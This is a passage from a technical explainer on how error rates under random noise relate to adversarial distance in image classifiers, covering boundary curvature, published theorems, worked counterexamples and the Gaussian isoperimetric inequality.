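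PGD is less prone to this problem because it recalculates the slope at every step and often starts from a random point. But repeated steps don't always solve it, since a ten-step attack was also unusually ineffective on images in the curved regions.

No published work appears to repeat the 1% experiment on vision transformers, or on any image model from 2025 or 2026. A convincing repeat would need to use several attacks with random starts and plot each image separately.

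## Why can a curved boundary look flat to random noise?

A neural network's boundary is curved, and random noise moves an image far enough for the curvature to matter. At σ = 0.1, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image about 5.54, nearly all of it parallel to the tangent plane, the flat surface that touches the boundary at the point nearest the clean image. If that point is 0.23 from the clean image, a boundary that curves a few tenths away from the plane over a distance of 5.54 would make the linear prediction inaccurate.

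But the noise spreads this movement over 3,071 perpendicular directions along the plane, shifting the image by only about 0.1 in each. After a sideways step of length t, a boundary whose best-fitting circle has radius R is about t²/(2R) from its tangent plane. For a sharp bend of radius 1 and a step of 0.1, this gap is 0.005, or 2% of the distance to the boundary.

A few sharply curved directions therefore have little effect on the error rate in random noise, but gentle curvature in thousands of directions can change it a lot, because the small departures from flatness add up unless bends toward the image cancel bends away from it.

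### A theorem for gently curved boundaries

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues proved that the square-root rule for linear classifiers still holds when the boundary has limited curvature. The rule applies to an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions out of n, which form a random subspace. If m = 1, the attacker can only move back and forth along one random line, which is how Fawzi and colleagues model random noise.

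For a linear classifier, the length of the smallest successful perturbation in the subspace lies between √ζ₁ · d√(n/m) and √ζ₂ · d√(n/m), where ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on δ, the allowed chance that each bound fails. At δ = 0.05 and m = 250, √ζ₁ is 0.90 and √ζ₂ is 1.13. At m = 1 they are 0.31 and 33. The upper value is so large because a single random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away.

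Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature of the boundary between two classes by fitting balls against it. At each point on the boundary, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The curvature κ is the inverse of the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero. A boundary made of widely separated spheres of radius R has curvature 1/R.

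Under this strict definition, one sharp corner makes κ infinite, however far it is from the image. Thin regions also count as curved. If two flat boundaries are 0.1 apart, the largest ball that fits between them has radius 0.05, so κ is 20. The theorem considers one pair of classes at a time because even a linear classifier's full boundary can have corners where three classes meet.

The theorem requires that

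κd ≤ 0.2m / (ζ₂n).

The smallest perturbation in the subspace then has a length between 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times d√(n/m), with probability above 1 − 4δ. The condition includes the factor m/n because an attacker confined to the subspace must travel about d√(n/m), and over that distance a boundary of curvature κ bends by about ½κd²n/m. That bend is small compared with d only if κd is small compared with m/n.

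### The rule in four networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the square-root rule on LeNet, an early convolutional network, and on two larger ones, VGG-F and VGG-19. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a new random subspace and searched it with a method similar to DeepFool. They divided the length of the perturbation they found there by the length of the unrestricted one, then multiplied by √(m/n). If the rule holds, the result should be close to 1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for each fraction m/n.

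| Network and dataset | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

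The rule's average error never exceeds 10%. Part of this accuracy may come from finding both lengths with similar searches, since an overshoot common to both cancels in the ratio.

Some of the spread would appear even if the boundaries were flat, because random subspaces differ in how much of the boundary's normal vector lies in them. On MNIST, a hundredth of the coordinates is about 8, so a flat two-class boundary would give a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.33, close to LeNet's 1.05 and 0.34. On ImageNet, where a hundredth is about 1,500 coordinates, the standard deviation for a flat boundary would be only 0.02. The measured values of 0.06 and 0.08 suggest that these boundaries follow the rule closely but are not exactly flat, although imprecise searches could also add to the spread.

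### How far does the theorem reach?

The table stops at m/n = 1/100, where the search meets the boundary about 10d from the image. Noise with a 1% error rate reaches 24d from the image on CIFAR-10 and 166d on ImageNet, so the experiment tested the boundary's shape over less than half of that distance on CIFAR-10 and about 6% of it on ImageNet.

The theorem's condition is extreme for a single random line. With m = 1, n = 3,072 and δ = 0.05, ζ₂ is about 1,087, so the radius of curvature must be at least 5 × 1,087 × 3,072, or about 17 million, times the adversarial distance d. If d is 0.23, the radius must be nearly 4 million, while opposite corners of the cube containing every possible CIFAR-10 image are only 55 apart. A boundary that met this condition would be effectively flat. With 31 random directions, about a hundredth of the total, the required radius falls to about 1,200d.

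The version for several classes is weaker still. With ten classes, it holds with probability above 1 − 48δ, which is negative at δ = 0.05 and so guarantees nothing. A smaller δ would give a real guarantee but require an even flatter boundary.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the rule may still hold when the radius is smaller than 17 million times d. The condition is so strict because it has to cover every boundary with a given κ, including those that bend equally in all directions, as well as random lines that run nearly parallel to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues point out that knowing more about the boundary's shape would permit a weaker condition. The theorem proves that a sufficiently flat boundary behaves like a plane, but it can't explain why the boundaries of real networks also seem to behave that way, because they are surely less flat than the theorem requires.

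Fawzi and colleagues assumed that the boundary's curvature is small, and one of the paper's conference reviewers asked how anyone could know the curvature for a general classifier. The published version supports the assumption mainly with pictures of planes that contain the adversarial perturbation and one random direction. In these planes, the boundaries look almost straight except where classes meet. They considered κ itself too difficult to estimate in so many dimensions, so they used the curvature visible in one of the pictures instead. With that value, the theorem's condition held for subspaces with about a thousandth of the dimensions. They acknowledged that this isn't a measurement of κ, which depends on the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary.

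### A looser kind of flatness

Franceschi and colleagues replaced the ball-based curvature with a condition that applies only near the image. They call a boundary locally approximately flat if, within a ball of radius η around the image, it stays between two planes parallel to the tangent plane. One plane is slightly closer to the image, at distance (1 − γ)d, and the other is slightly farther away, at distance (1 + γ)d. If γ is zero, the boundary inside the ball is exactly flat.

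The boundary may have any number of small kinks between the two planes. This matters for ReLU networks, which are built from max(x, 0) and have boundaries made of flat pieces joined at edges. The ball-based curvature of such an edge is infinite, so the 2016 theorem doesn't apply to these networks directly.

For two classes, the definition leads straight to a bound on the linear estimate. Suppose that all the noisy copies stay inside the ball. Every copy that moves less than (1 − γ)d toward the boundary is classified correctly, and every copy that moves more than (1 + γ)d is an error. Hence

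Φ(−(1 + γ)d/σ) ≤ μ ≤ Φ(−(1 − γ)d/σ),

and the linear estimate lies between (1 − γ)d and (1 + γ)d. If the boundary stays within 10% of flat, the estimate is within 10% of the true distance.

Franceschi and colleagues add that their results still hold if the noisy copies obey the condition only with high probability. They therefore also cover boundaries with sharp bends that noise rarely reaches. The number of curved directions matters far more than the sharpness of the sharpest bend. For a CIFAR-10 image with a 1% noise error rate and γ = 0.1, a boundary that curves equally in every direction must stay between the planes out to about 24d, which requires a radius of curvature of about 2,900d. If the boundary curves in only one direction, a radius of 4d is enough for 95% of the noisy copies.

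Their theorem for Gaussian noise allows any pattern of correlation between coordinates. As with a linear classifier, only the noise's standard deviation along the normal matters, but here the normal is taken at the nearest boundary point. At an error rate of 1%, the theorem places this standard deviation between 0.31(1 − γ)d and 1.13(1 + γ)d, provided the ball is large enough to hold nearly all the noise. For an exactly flat boundary, it is 0.43d. The range is wide because the theorem uses general inequalities, while the linear formula uses the exact bell curve.

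### From distance to noise

In their VGG-19 experiments, Franceschi and colleagues use the linear estimate in reverse, predicting noise tolerance from adversarial distance. The two are proportional at a fixed error rate, so a test of one prediction also gives evidence about the other.

Besides uniform noise, Franceschi and colleagues tested Gaussian noise that affected only the nearly white pixels of an image, using 30,000 ImageNet images and an error rate of 15%. The theory predicted that the tolerated noise would have a length between ½√n and 2√n times the adversarial distance. Averages over images with similar amounts of white mostly fell in this range, but very white images tolerated more noise than predicted. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise isn't randomly oriented relative to the boundary. Within the predicted range, the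 linear estimate of adversarial distance would be within about a factor of two of the distance that DeepFool found.

They also predicted how coarsely one can round an image's pixel values before its class changes, treating the rounding errors as uniform noise. For 8,000 ImageNet images, the predictions approximated the measured limits well. Most images kept their class with as few as 3 bits, despite visible damage.

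Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, tried to predict the error rate itself for MNIST digits, which is a harder test. They trained three classifiers with different amounts of regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights. For each correctly classified image, they searched along the gradient for the smallest perturbation that changed the answer. They then approximated the distribution of these perturbation sizes with a bell curve, calculated how often noise along one direction would exceed them, and added the error rate on clean images.

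| Regularization | Mean distance | Errors at σ = 0.1 (measured / predicted) | Errors at σ = 0.3 (measured / predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.27 | 12.0% / 12.1% | 40.1% / 25.5% |
| Medium | 0.47 | 8.2% / 10.2% | 22.4% / 17.0% |
| Strong | 1.27 | 9.2% / 11.6% | 11.3% / 12.6% |

The predictions get the general pattern right, but one of them is far too low. Curvature can't be the cause, because these classifiers compute a linear score for each digit and choose the highest, so every boundary between two digits is flat. Lyu and colleagues recognised that the predictions could be too low because the method counts only the nearest boundary, while noise can push an image across any of nine. They also noted that the bell curve can make predictions too high, because it gives some images negative distances and so predicts about 3% extra errors even without noise. A poor match between noise errors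 and distances therefore doesn't by itself show that a boundary is curved.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

At each point, a smooth boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of n − 1 perpendicular directions along the surface. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, calculated them for two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary point nearest each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The large majority were close to zero, and a few were clearly positive or negative.

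The strongly curved directions were largely the same across images. The researchers collected such directions from 100 training images and found that LeNet's boundary also curved along them near other images. They then measured how much of each perturbation's length lay within the 200 most important shared directions. The share was 25% for random noise, as expected for any 200 of 3,072 directions, but 64% for adversarial perturbations in LeNet and 60% in NiN. LeNet also tolerated much more noise outside these directions than within them.

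This pattern is close to what the linear prediction requires. The boundary can bend much in only a few hundred directions, and noise moves the image by only about σ in each. An attack searches among the directions in which the boundary is close and curved, so it may encounter a much more irregular part of the boundary than noise does.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues found the same contrast in ResNet-50, a newer design, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026). The boundary near 50 CIFAR-10 images was much flatter within random subspaces than within subspaces built from adversarial directions. They replaced the networks' ReLU units with a smooth alternative so that the curvature was well defined.

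Their distance measurements show how far from flat the whole boundary is. For each of 100 images, they found the nearest error, then the nearest error in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 perpendicular directions. In an ordinary network, every image had an error within a distance of 0.5 in each of the first ten directions. A single flat boundary can't produce this result, because any direction perpendicular to its normal runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. Unless the search badly missed the normal, the extra errors must come from bends or from the boundaries of other classes. However, these 50 directions account for less than 2% of the squared length of random noise.

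Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter. Surprisingly, the adversarially trained network departed most from the linear prediction in the 1% experiment. This may be because images that are more resistant to noise need heavier noise to reach a 1% error rate. Heavier noise spreads farther along the boundary, so a gentler bend can have as much effect. In ordinary networks, the average curvature was mostly negative, which in Paiton and colleagues' convention means the boundary bends away from the image. The 2017 text also reports a bias toward negative curvature, but one of its tables reverses the signs.

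The two studies disagree about how to calculate curvature. Paiton and colleagues consider several earlier formulas incorrect, including one from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). They tested the formulas on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. For the 2016 formula, the average errors they list equal 1/(rn), the error you would get by calculating all n − 1 curvatures correctly and adding one zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface. The extra zero has little effect when there are thousands of dimensions.

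A more serious fault in the formula printed in the 2017 study is that its projection onto the tangent plane is correct only when the gradient has length 1. If the study's actual calculations had the same fault, its individual curvature values are unreliable. Paiton and colleagues also found that boundaries are nearly flat along random directions, using their own formula, so that finding doesn't depend on the 2017 values.

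### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians have proved more about networks that have random weights, as they do before training, and a single output whose sign gives the class. A linear classifier with random weights and no constant term shows what to expect. Its boundary is a plane through the origin with a random normal, so the distance from an n-dimensional input x to the boundary is only about ‖x‖/√n, which is much smaller than ‖x‖ when n is large.

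In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that most random ReLU networks have errors at this distance, up to logarithmic factors, if each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that the slope of the output stays above a fixed minimum throughout a ball around the input, so following the slope eventually changes the output's sign. This doesn't prove that the network is nearly linear, because the slope can stay steep while its direction changes.

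Later theorems come closer to linearity. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one step along the initial gradient is enough to find an adversarial example in random two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proved a similar result for a broader range of networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses convolutional networks.

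*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that random ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers are nearly linear near an input. As the layers get wider, the change in slope within a certain ball around the input becomes negligible. The ball is large enough to contain the nearest error, so the network behaves like a linear function all the way to the boundary.

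However, the ball in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem is too small to contain the noise, because its radius is a vanishing fraction of ‖x‖. If the nearest error is about ‖x‖/√n away, noise with a 1% error rate has a length of about 0.43‖x‖, which is comparable to the length of the input. The theorem explains why the nearest error is close, but it doesn't establish that the boundary stays flat over the much larger region that the noise reaches, so it doesn't prove that the noise error rate predicts the distance. Its assumptions are also far from practice. Even with one hidden layer, the proof requires the smallest width to exceed a multiple of the 240th power of the logarithm of the largest width.

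*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* found that the boundary of a random network can become exponentially more curved as the number of layers grows. This is compatible with the near-linear results because those are for a fixed number of layers, and because a boundary can curve sharply in a few directions but only slightly in thousands of others.

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on trained networks of two to eight layers that classified MNIST digits as even or odd. They scaled the images so that ‖x‖/√n was 1, and for most of 1,000 images they found a misclassified point within a few units of the image. The random-network theory predicts distances of this size, but the experiment didn't measure errors in noise.

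## When is the linear estimate too large or too small?

The linear estimate treats the boundary as flat, so its error depends on the boundary's actual shape. Three invented examples show the main ways the estimate can fail. Each is a boundary around an image with 3,072 coordinates, the same number as a CIFAR-10 image.

### A slight bend in every direction

Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance d. Let x be the sideways displacement, meaning the part of a movement that runs parallel to the tangent plane. A smoothly curved boundary then lies at a height above the image, measured along the normal, of approximately

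d + ½ xᵀHx.

The matrix H describes the boundary's curvature. In coordinates along the principal directions, xᵀHx is h₁x₁² + h₂x₂² + …, with one curvature for each of the 3,071 sideways directions. The boundary bends away from the image in directions where the curvature is positive and toward it where the curvature is negative.

Gaussian noise moves a copy by σz along the normal and by σz₁, σz₂ and so on along the sideways directions, where every z is an independent standard normal variable. The copy is an error if σz exceeds d + ½σ²(h₁z₁² + h₂z₂² + …). Each squared variable averages 1, so the average height of the boundary above the image is d + ½σ² trace(H), where the trace is the sum of all the curvatures. With thousands of small contributions, this height barely changes from copy to copy. The noise error rate is therefore almost the same as for a flat boundary at that height, and

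linear estimate ≈ d + ½σ² trace(H).

The table applies this to three boundaries, all 0.2 from the image. Each cell gives the linear estimate, followed by the noise error rate.

| Curvature in every sideways direction | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 (away from the image) | 0.24 (one in a million) | 0.35 (0.02%) | 0.54 (0.014%) |
| 0 (flat) | 0.20 (0.003%) | 0.20 (2.3%) | 0.20 (9.1%) |
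| −0.01 (toward the image) | 0.16 (0.06%) | 0.05 (32%) | −0.15 (83%) |

The adversarial distance is 0.2 in all three rows. A boundary that bends toward the image has no point closer than d as long as its radius of curvature is larger than d, as Paiton and colleagues also note, and here the radius is 100. Yet at σ = 0.1 the error rates differ by a factor of more than 1,500, and the estimates differ by a factor of more than seven.

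At σ = 0.1, even an average curvature of 0.0013 changes an estimate of 0.2 by 10%. A circle with that curvature has a radius of about 770, which is 14 times the diagonal of the cube that contains every possible CIFAR-10 image.

Curvatures of opposite sign cancel in the trace. If half the directions have a curvature of +0.01 and half −0.01, the estimate at σ = 0.1 is 0.1998. The cancellation is less complete for sharper bends, because the height of the boundary then varies noticeably between copies. This variation acts like extra noise along the normal and lowers the estimate. Including it gives

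linear estimate ≈ (d + ½σ² trace(H)) / √(1 + ½σ² trace(H²)).

With balanced curvatures of ±0.1, the estimate falls to 0.186. With ±0.5, it is 0.09, less than half the true distance, even though the curvatures add up to almost zero.

Han and colleagues give a related bound for their method of predicting error rates from the network's slope. For two classes and a quadratic boundary, the bound grows with the noise level and with the largest curvature relative to the slope. If the largest curvature is small, the average must be small too, but the bound doesn't account for positive and negative curvatures cancelling in the average. For three or more classes, the printed version multiplies the curvature terms of all the boundaries. One flat boundary would then make the bound zero however curved the others were, which can't be right.

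Reliability engineers, who calculate how often a structure or device fails, use the same two approximations. The first-order reliability method (FORM) finds the nearest failure point and treats the boundary there as flat, while the second-order method (SORM) also corrects for curvature. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) compares both with a new sampling method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. These methods estimate the error rate from a known distance, the reverse of the linear estimate.

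The curvature formula also shows that slight bending would explain the mismatches in the image slices that Gilmer and colleagues published. For the picture mistaken for a frog, the estimate was 0.115 at σ = 0.04, and the attack found an error at 0.159. An average curvature of 0.018 toward the image would account for the whole gap, and less would be enough if the attack missed a closer error. For the ImageNet picture, the estimate of 0.246 at σ = 0.08 was at least 0.057 too large. With about 150,000 coordinates, an average curvature of 0.00012 away from the image would produce that difference, though other departures from flatness could too.

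### Testing for curvature with several noise levels

Error rates at several noise levels can sometimes separate distance from curvature, which a single error rate can't do. If the boundary between two classes is flat, the estimate is the same at every σ. If the boundary is gently curved, a plot of the estimate against σ² should be a straight line with intercept d and slope ½ trace(H).

Two noise levels are enough for a rough correction. If the second is twice the first, the corrected distance is

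d ≈ (4 × first estimate − second estimate) / 3.

In the table's first row, the unrounded estimates at σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1 are 0.238 and 0.354, which give 0.2. The third row also gives 0.2. An error rate above 50% on a correctly classified image rules out a single flat boundary.

The 1% experiment can't detect such a drift because it uses only one noise level for each image. It would also have no data point for the boundary in the first row, where the error rate never reaches 1%. The rate peaks at about 0.023% near σ = 0.11 and then falls, because heavier noise moves the copies sideways to places where the boundary has curved away. Under the curvature formula, a boundary 0.2 away can reach an error rate of 1% only if its average curvature away from the image is below about 0.0044. In a real network, heavy noise would probably push such an image into some other class eventually, and the estimate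 would then describe a different part of the boundary.

The check works best at low noise levels, where the quadratic approximation is most accurate, but errors can be extremely rare at those levels. Even a flat boundary at a distance of 0.2 produces only about three errors in 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.05. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, developed a sampling method for such rare errors. It repeatedly discards the noisy copies that are farthest from causing an error, duplicates the others and moves them using the network's gradients. On a linear classifier with a true error rate of one in a trillion, it clearly outperformed methods that ignore the gradients.

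The estimate can drift with σ even when every boundary is flat. For example, a ten-class linear classifier might have nine flat boundaries around an image, each 0.2 away and at right angles to the others. The total error rate then gives an estimate of 0.17 at σ = 0.05 and 0.09 at σ = 0.1, because noise can cause an error by crossing any of the nine boundaries, and this lowers the estimate more as σ grows. Counting only the errors that land in one particular class removes most of this effect. Estimates that fall on a straight line when plotted against σ² are also better evidence of curvature than a difference between two estimates, so a careful check needs at least three noise levels.

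### A ball of correct answers

The linear estimate can be much too small if errors surround the image on all sides. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere inside a ball centred on the image and wrong everywhere outside. The adversarial distance is then the ball's radius, and the noise error rate is the probability that a noisy copy of the image lands outside the ball.

Nearly all the noisy copies lie at almost the same distance from the image, so for an error rate of 1%, the ball's radius must be slightly larger than that distance. At σ = 0.1 the radius is 5.71, about 24.5 times the linear estimate of 0.23. Raising σ by 6% increases the error rate from 1% to 99%, whereas with a flat boundary it would increase only to 1.4%. Testing at two noise levels would therefore distinguish the ball from a flat boundary.

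No error set with a 1% noise error rate can be farther than 5.71 from the image. If one were, every point within 5.71 and some points beyond would be correct, so fewer than 1% of the noisy copies could be errors.

### A spike of errors

The estimate can also be far too large. A flat boundary 0.23 from the image gives an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. If we add a cylinder of errors with a radius of 0.1 that begins 0.05 from the image and runs outward, the adversarial distance drops to 0.05. But noisy copies typically land about 5.5 from the cylinder's axis, and the chance that one falls inside is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. The error rate is therefore practically unchanged, and the estimate stays at 0.23, almost five times too large. If the cylinder began 0.001 from the image, the estimate would be more than 200 times too large.

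Testing at several noise levels doesn't solve this problem. Weaker noise keeps the copies closer to the axis but makes them less likely to reach the cylinder's near end. With 10,000 copies, noise can reveal the cylinder only if its radius is at least about 15 times its distance from the image.

Random noise can miss a region of errors even when the region looks wide. For example, a cone of errors might have its tip 0.05 from the image and sides at 80 degrees to its axis, so that its radius grows by 5.7 for every unit of depth. In an ordinary drawing, this cone would look like a shallow bump on a flat wall. But at σ = 0.1 only about one noisy copy in 10²⁴ lands in it, so the linear estimate is about 1, or 20 times the true distance. At any noise level, fewer than one copy in 10²¹ would land in the cone.

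The linear estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the clean image's adversarial distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, a 1% error rate alone guarantees only that some error lies within 57σ, roughly the length of the noise vector, and it doesn't rule out an error arbitrarily close to the image. This is one reason to treat the two kinds of robustness as separate measures, as *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) does. Conversely, Tit, Furon and Rousset point out that a successful attack doesn't show whether the error it found is isolated or belongs to a large set.

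### Filaments and clusters

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, considered how the shape of an error region affects two simple defences. One adds Gaussian noise to every image before classification, and the other applies a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves sharp edges. The researchers fixed the total volume of adversarial points within a certain distance of the image and asked which arrangement of those points would defeat each defence.

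Adding random noise to an attacked image works well as a defence if the adversarial points form thin filaments, because a small random movement usually takes the image out of the filament, but it works badly if they form a large ball around the image. An idealised filter moves an altered image back toward the original, so its worst case is a thin cylinder of adversarial points that reaches close to the original, the same shape as the spike that makes the linear estimate too large.

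These shapes are theoretical best and worst cases, and the experiments don't show which ones networks have. Stalder and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with perturbations of length 0.51. The plain network classified 1.3% of the attacked images correctly. Filtering raised the accuracy to 11.9%, noise to 49.6%, and noise followed by filtering to 58.5%.

Filaments are only one possible explanation for the large benefit from noise. The researchers also added the noise during training, which changes the boundary itself. Random noise makes an attack's gradients less reliable as well. The noise-trained network classified 25.5% of images correctly under a standard attack that limits the change to each pixel value, but only 12.0% under an attack that averages its gradients over many draws of noise. Noise would help even if the boundary were flat, because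 an attack that stops exactly at the boundary fails half the time when the classifier adds noise that is equally likely to move the image to either side.

A cluster of errors can be much wider than the length of an attack and still be too small for noise to hit often. A ball of errors with a radius of 1 would be almost four times as wide as the 0.51 attack is long, but noise at σ = 0.1 moves copies more than five times the ball's radius, and they would almost never land in it. Filaments and moderate-sized clusters both make the linear estimate too large if there are no other errors nearby.

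### Measurements around real images

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, more directly tested a half-space model, in which the errors at a fixed distance from an image form a spherical cap around the adversarial direction. They used PGD to find an adversarial direction for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew 100 random directions of the same length. They gradually turned each random direction toward the adversarial one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and recorded when the classifier began to fail.

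If the errors form a single cap, all 100 paths should enter it at nearly the same point on the scale. The transitions were fairly sharp, with accuracy typically falling from 75% to 25% over about 0.11 of the scale. Yuezhang and Wei take this as support for the model. Transitions were more gradual for a small group of images that lay close to the boundary, and the classifier often failed on these images even with random perturbations.

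But a perfectly flat boundary would give a much sharper transition. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions vary very little in their alignment with the adversarial direction, so the fall from 75% to 25% should span at most 0.024 of the scale. The measured transition is more than four times as wide. Coarse steps along the scale, bends in the boundary, or additional error regions could each explain part of the difference. The test also covers only short distances. The study's CIFAR-10 attacks had a length of about 1.1, whereas noise at σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5.

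Paiton and colleagues searched for errors in perpendicular directions and found evidence against narrow spikes. A single narrow spike would produce one close error and then much more distant ones. In an ordinarily trained network, 98 of 100 images had their nearest error within 0.25. For 89 of them, the network also made an error within 0.25 in the tenth perpendicular direction.

Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between the perpendicular ones. The distance to the boundary mostly grew smoothly as they included more dimensions, but the boundary was sometimes much farther away between two close errors. They conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated points nor the result of sharp protrusions. This is good evidence that error regions are broad within the directions they searched, but they started from at most 50 perpendicular directions, which they chose because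 the boundary was close. The blunt cone shows that a region can be broad in every direction and still contain almost no noisy copies.

Their curvature measurements suggest that the linear estimate should be too large for ordinary networks, because the boundary bent away from the image on average. Every boundary point they examined had curvatures of both signs, which partly cancel. For the adversarially trained network in the 1% experiment, the estimate was instead too small, but a very slight bend toward the image could cause this. At σ = 0.3, an average curvature of 0.002 toward the image lowers the estimate by about 0.28.

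Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, measured how much decision boundary lies near the data. They sampled random points and used a one-step attack to check whether the boundary was within a small distance of each. The share of points that pass this check gives the volume of a thin tube around the boundary, which is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface area. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with less boundary near the data tended to be more accurate, but the pattern was less consistent for networks without convolutions.

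Surface area doesn't determine shape, since a large flat sheet and many small bumps can have the same area. Burfitt and colleagues note that repeating the measurement with tubes of different widths could reveal curvature, but they leave this to future work. As in the test with several noise levels, curvature changes how the result grows with scale.

The 1% experiment provides some evidence about spikes. If an attack found a spike close to an image, the measured distance would be far below the linear estimate. Most of the published points lie near the line, so PGD does not find such spikes near the typical image. Because the points are medians, a minority of images could still have them. A spike that both the noise and the attack missed would not affect the plot.

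## What can be proved without assuming a flat boundary?

A noise error rate guarantees little about the clean image's adversarial distance, but the expression −σΦ⁻¹(μ) also appears in two theorems that hold for error sets of any shape. One limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from an error. The other guarantees a minimum adversarial distance for the smoothed classifier, which returns the class the original network most often assigns to noisy copies.

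### Half-spaces grow the slowest

The theorem about noisy copies comes from the old problem of finding the shape that encloses a given area with the shortest boundary. The answer is a disc. Equivalently, if you widen shapes of equal area by the same small margin on every side, the disc gains the least area.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality replaces area with probability. Widening any error set by a margin r, so that it includes every point within r of an error, raises the probability that a noisy copy lands in it. Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved in 1974, and Christer Borell independently in 1975, that for a given starting probability this increase is smallest when the error set is a half-space.

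For a half-space the increase is easy to calculate. If the half-space begins at distance t from the clean image, its probability μ is Φ(−t/σ). Widening it moves the boundary to t − r, so the probability becomes Φ(−(t − r)/σ), which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ). Any other error set with the same μ gains at least as much, so

P(a noisy copy is within r of an error) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ).

Gilmer and colleagues use this inequality to limit the median. Let m be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error, so that half the copies lie within m of one. Setting r = m gives

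½ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + m/σ).

Since Φ(0) is one half and Φ always rises, the expression in brackets can't be above zero. Rearranging gives

m ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

for any μ below one half. For a half-space the two sides are equal. If μ is one half or more, at least half the copies are errors already, and m is zero.

At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of all noisy copies must therefore lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% within 0.47. This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that contains a modest share of it.

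### Why the clean image can be an exception

The inequality applies to noisy copies of an image but not to the clean image itself. Almost none of the copies land near the clean image, so it can be much closer to an error than they are, or much farther away. For example, if every point outside a ball around the clean image is an error, the median noisy copy is 0.17 from an error, while the clean image is 5.71 from one.

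The inequality also gives only an upper bound, so a low noise error rate allows a large median distance but doesn't ensure it. Suppose the errors formed parallel sheets, each a hundred-millionth of a unit thick and spaced 0.02 apart. About one noisy copy in two million would be an error, which at σ = 0.1 allows a median distance of up to 0.49. But no point would be more than 0.01 from a sheet.

### Five networks near the limit

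Because error sets like these sheets are possible, only measurement can show how close real networks come to the limit. Gilmer and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from every copy and recorded the median distance to the errors it found. They plotted this distance against the error rate at σ = 0.1 and against the noise level that produces a 1% error rate. Each point in these plots is a single image, whereas the plots for clean images grouped 50 per point.

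For all five networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they found the relationship "already close to optimal", or near the line where the two sides of the inequality are equal. PGD can overestimate distances, which moves points up toward the line and makes a network look closer to the limit than it is. But the theorem also provides a check that the 1% experiment lacks, because no true median can lie above the line, so a point well above it would show that the attack had failed.

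The result is good evidence that the errors around noisy copies don't form thin sheets or scattered specks, which would put nearly every copy much closer to an error. It is weaker evidence about the clean image. In the earlier example, the boundary is 0.2 from the image and bends away with a curvature of 0.01 in every sideways direction. At σ = 0.1, the median noisy copy is about 0.35 from an error, almost exactly at the limit, so the network would pass this test even though the linear estimate for the clean image is 75% too large. Even when the correct answers form a ball, the median distance is 71% of the limit.

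If a network is at the limit, the median distance from noisy copies to errors at a given noise level can increase only if the network makes fewer errors in that noise. Any defence that protects noisy images must therefore lower the noise error rate too.

### A guarantee for the smoothed classifier

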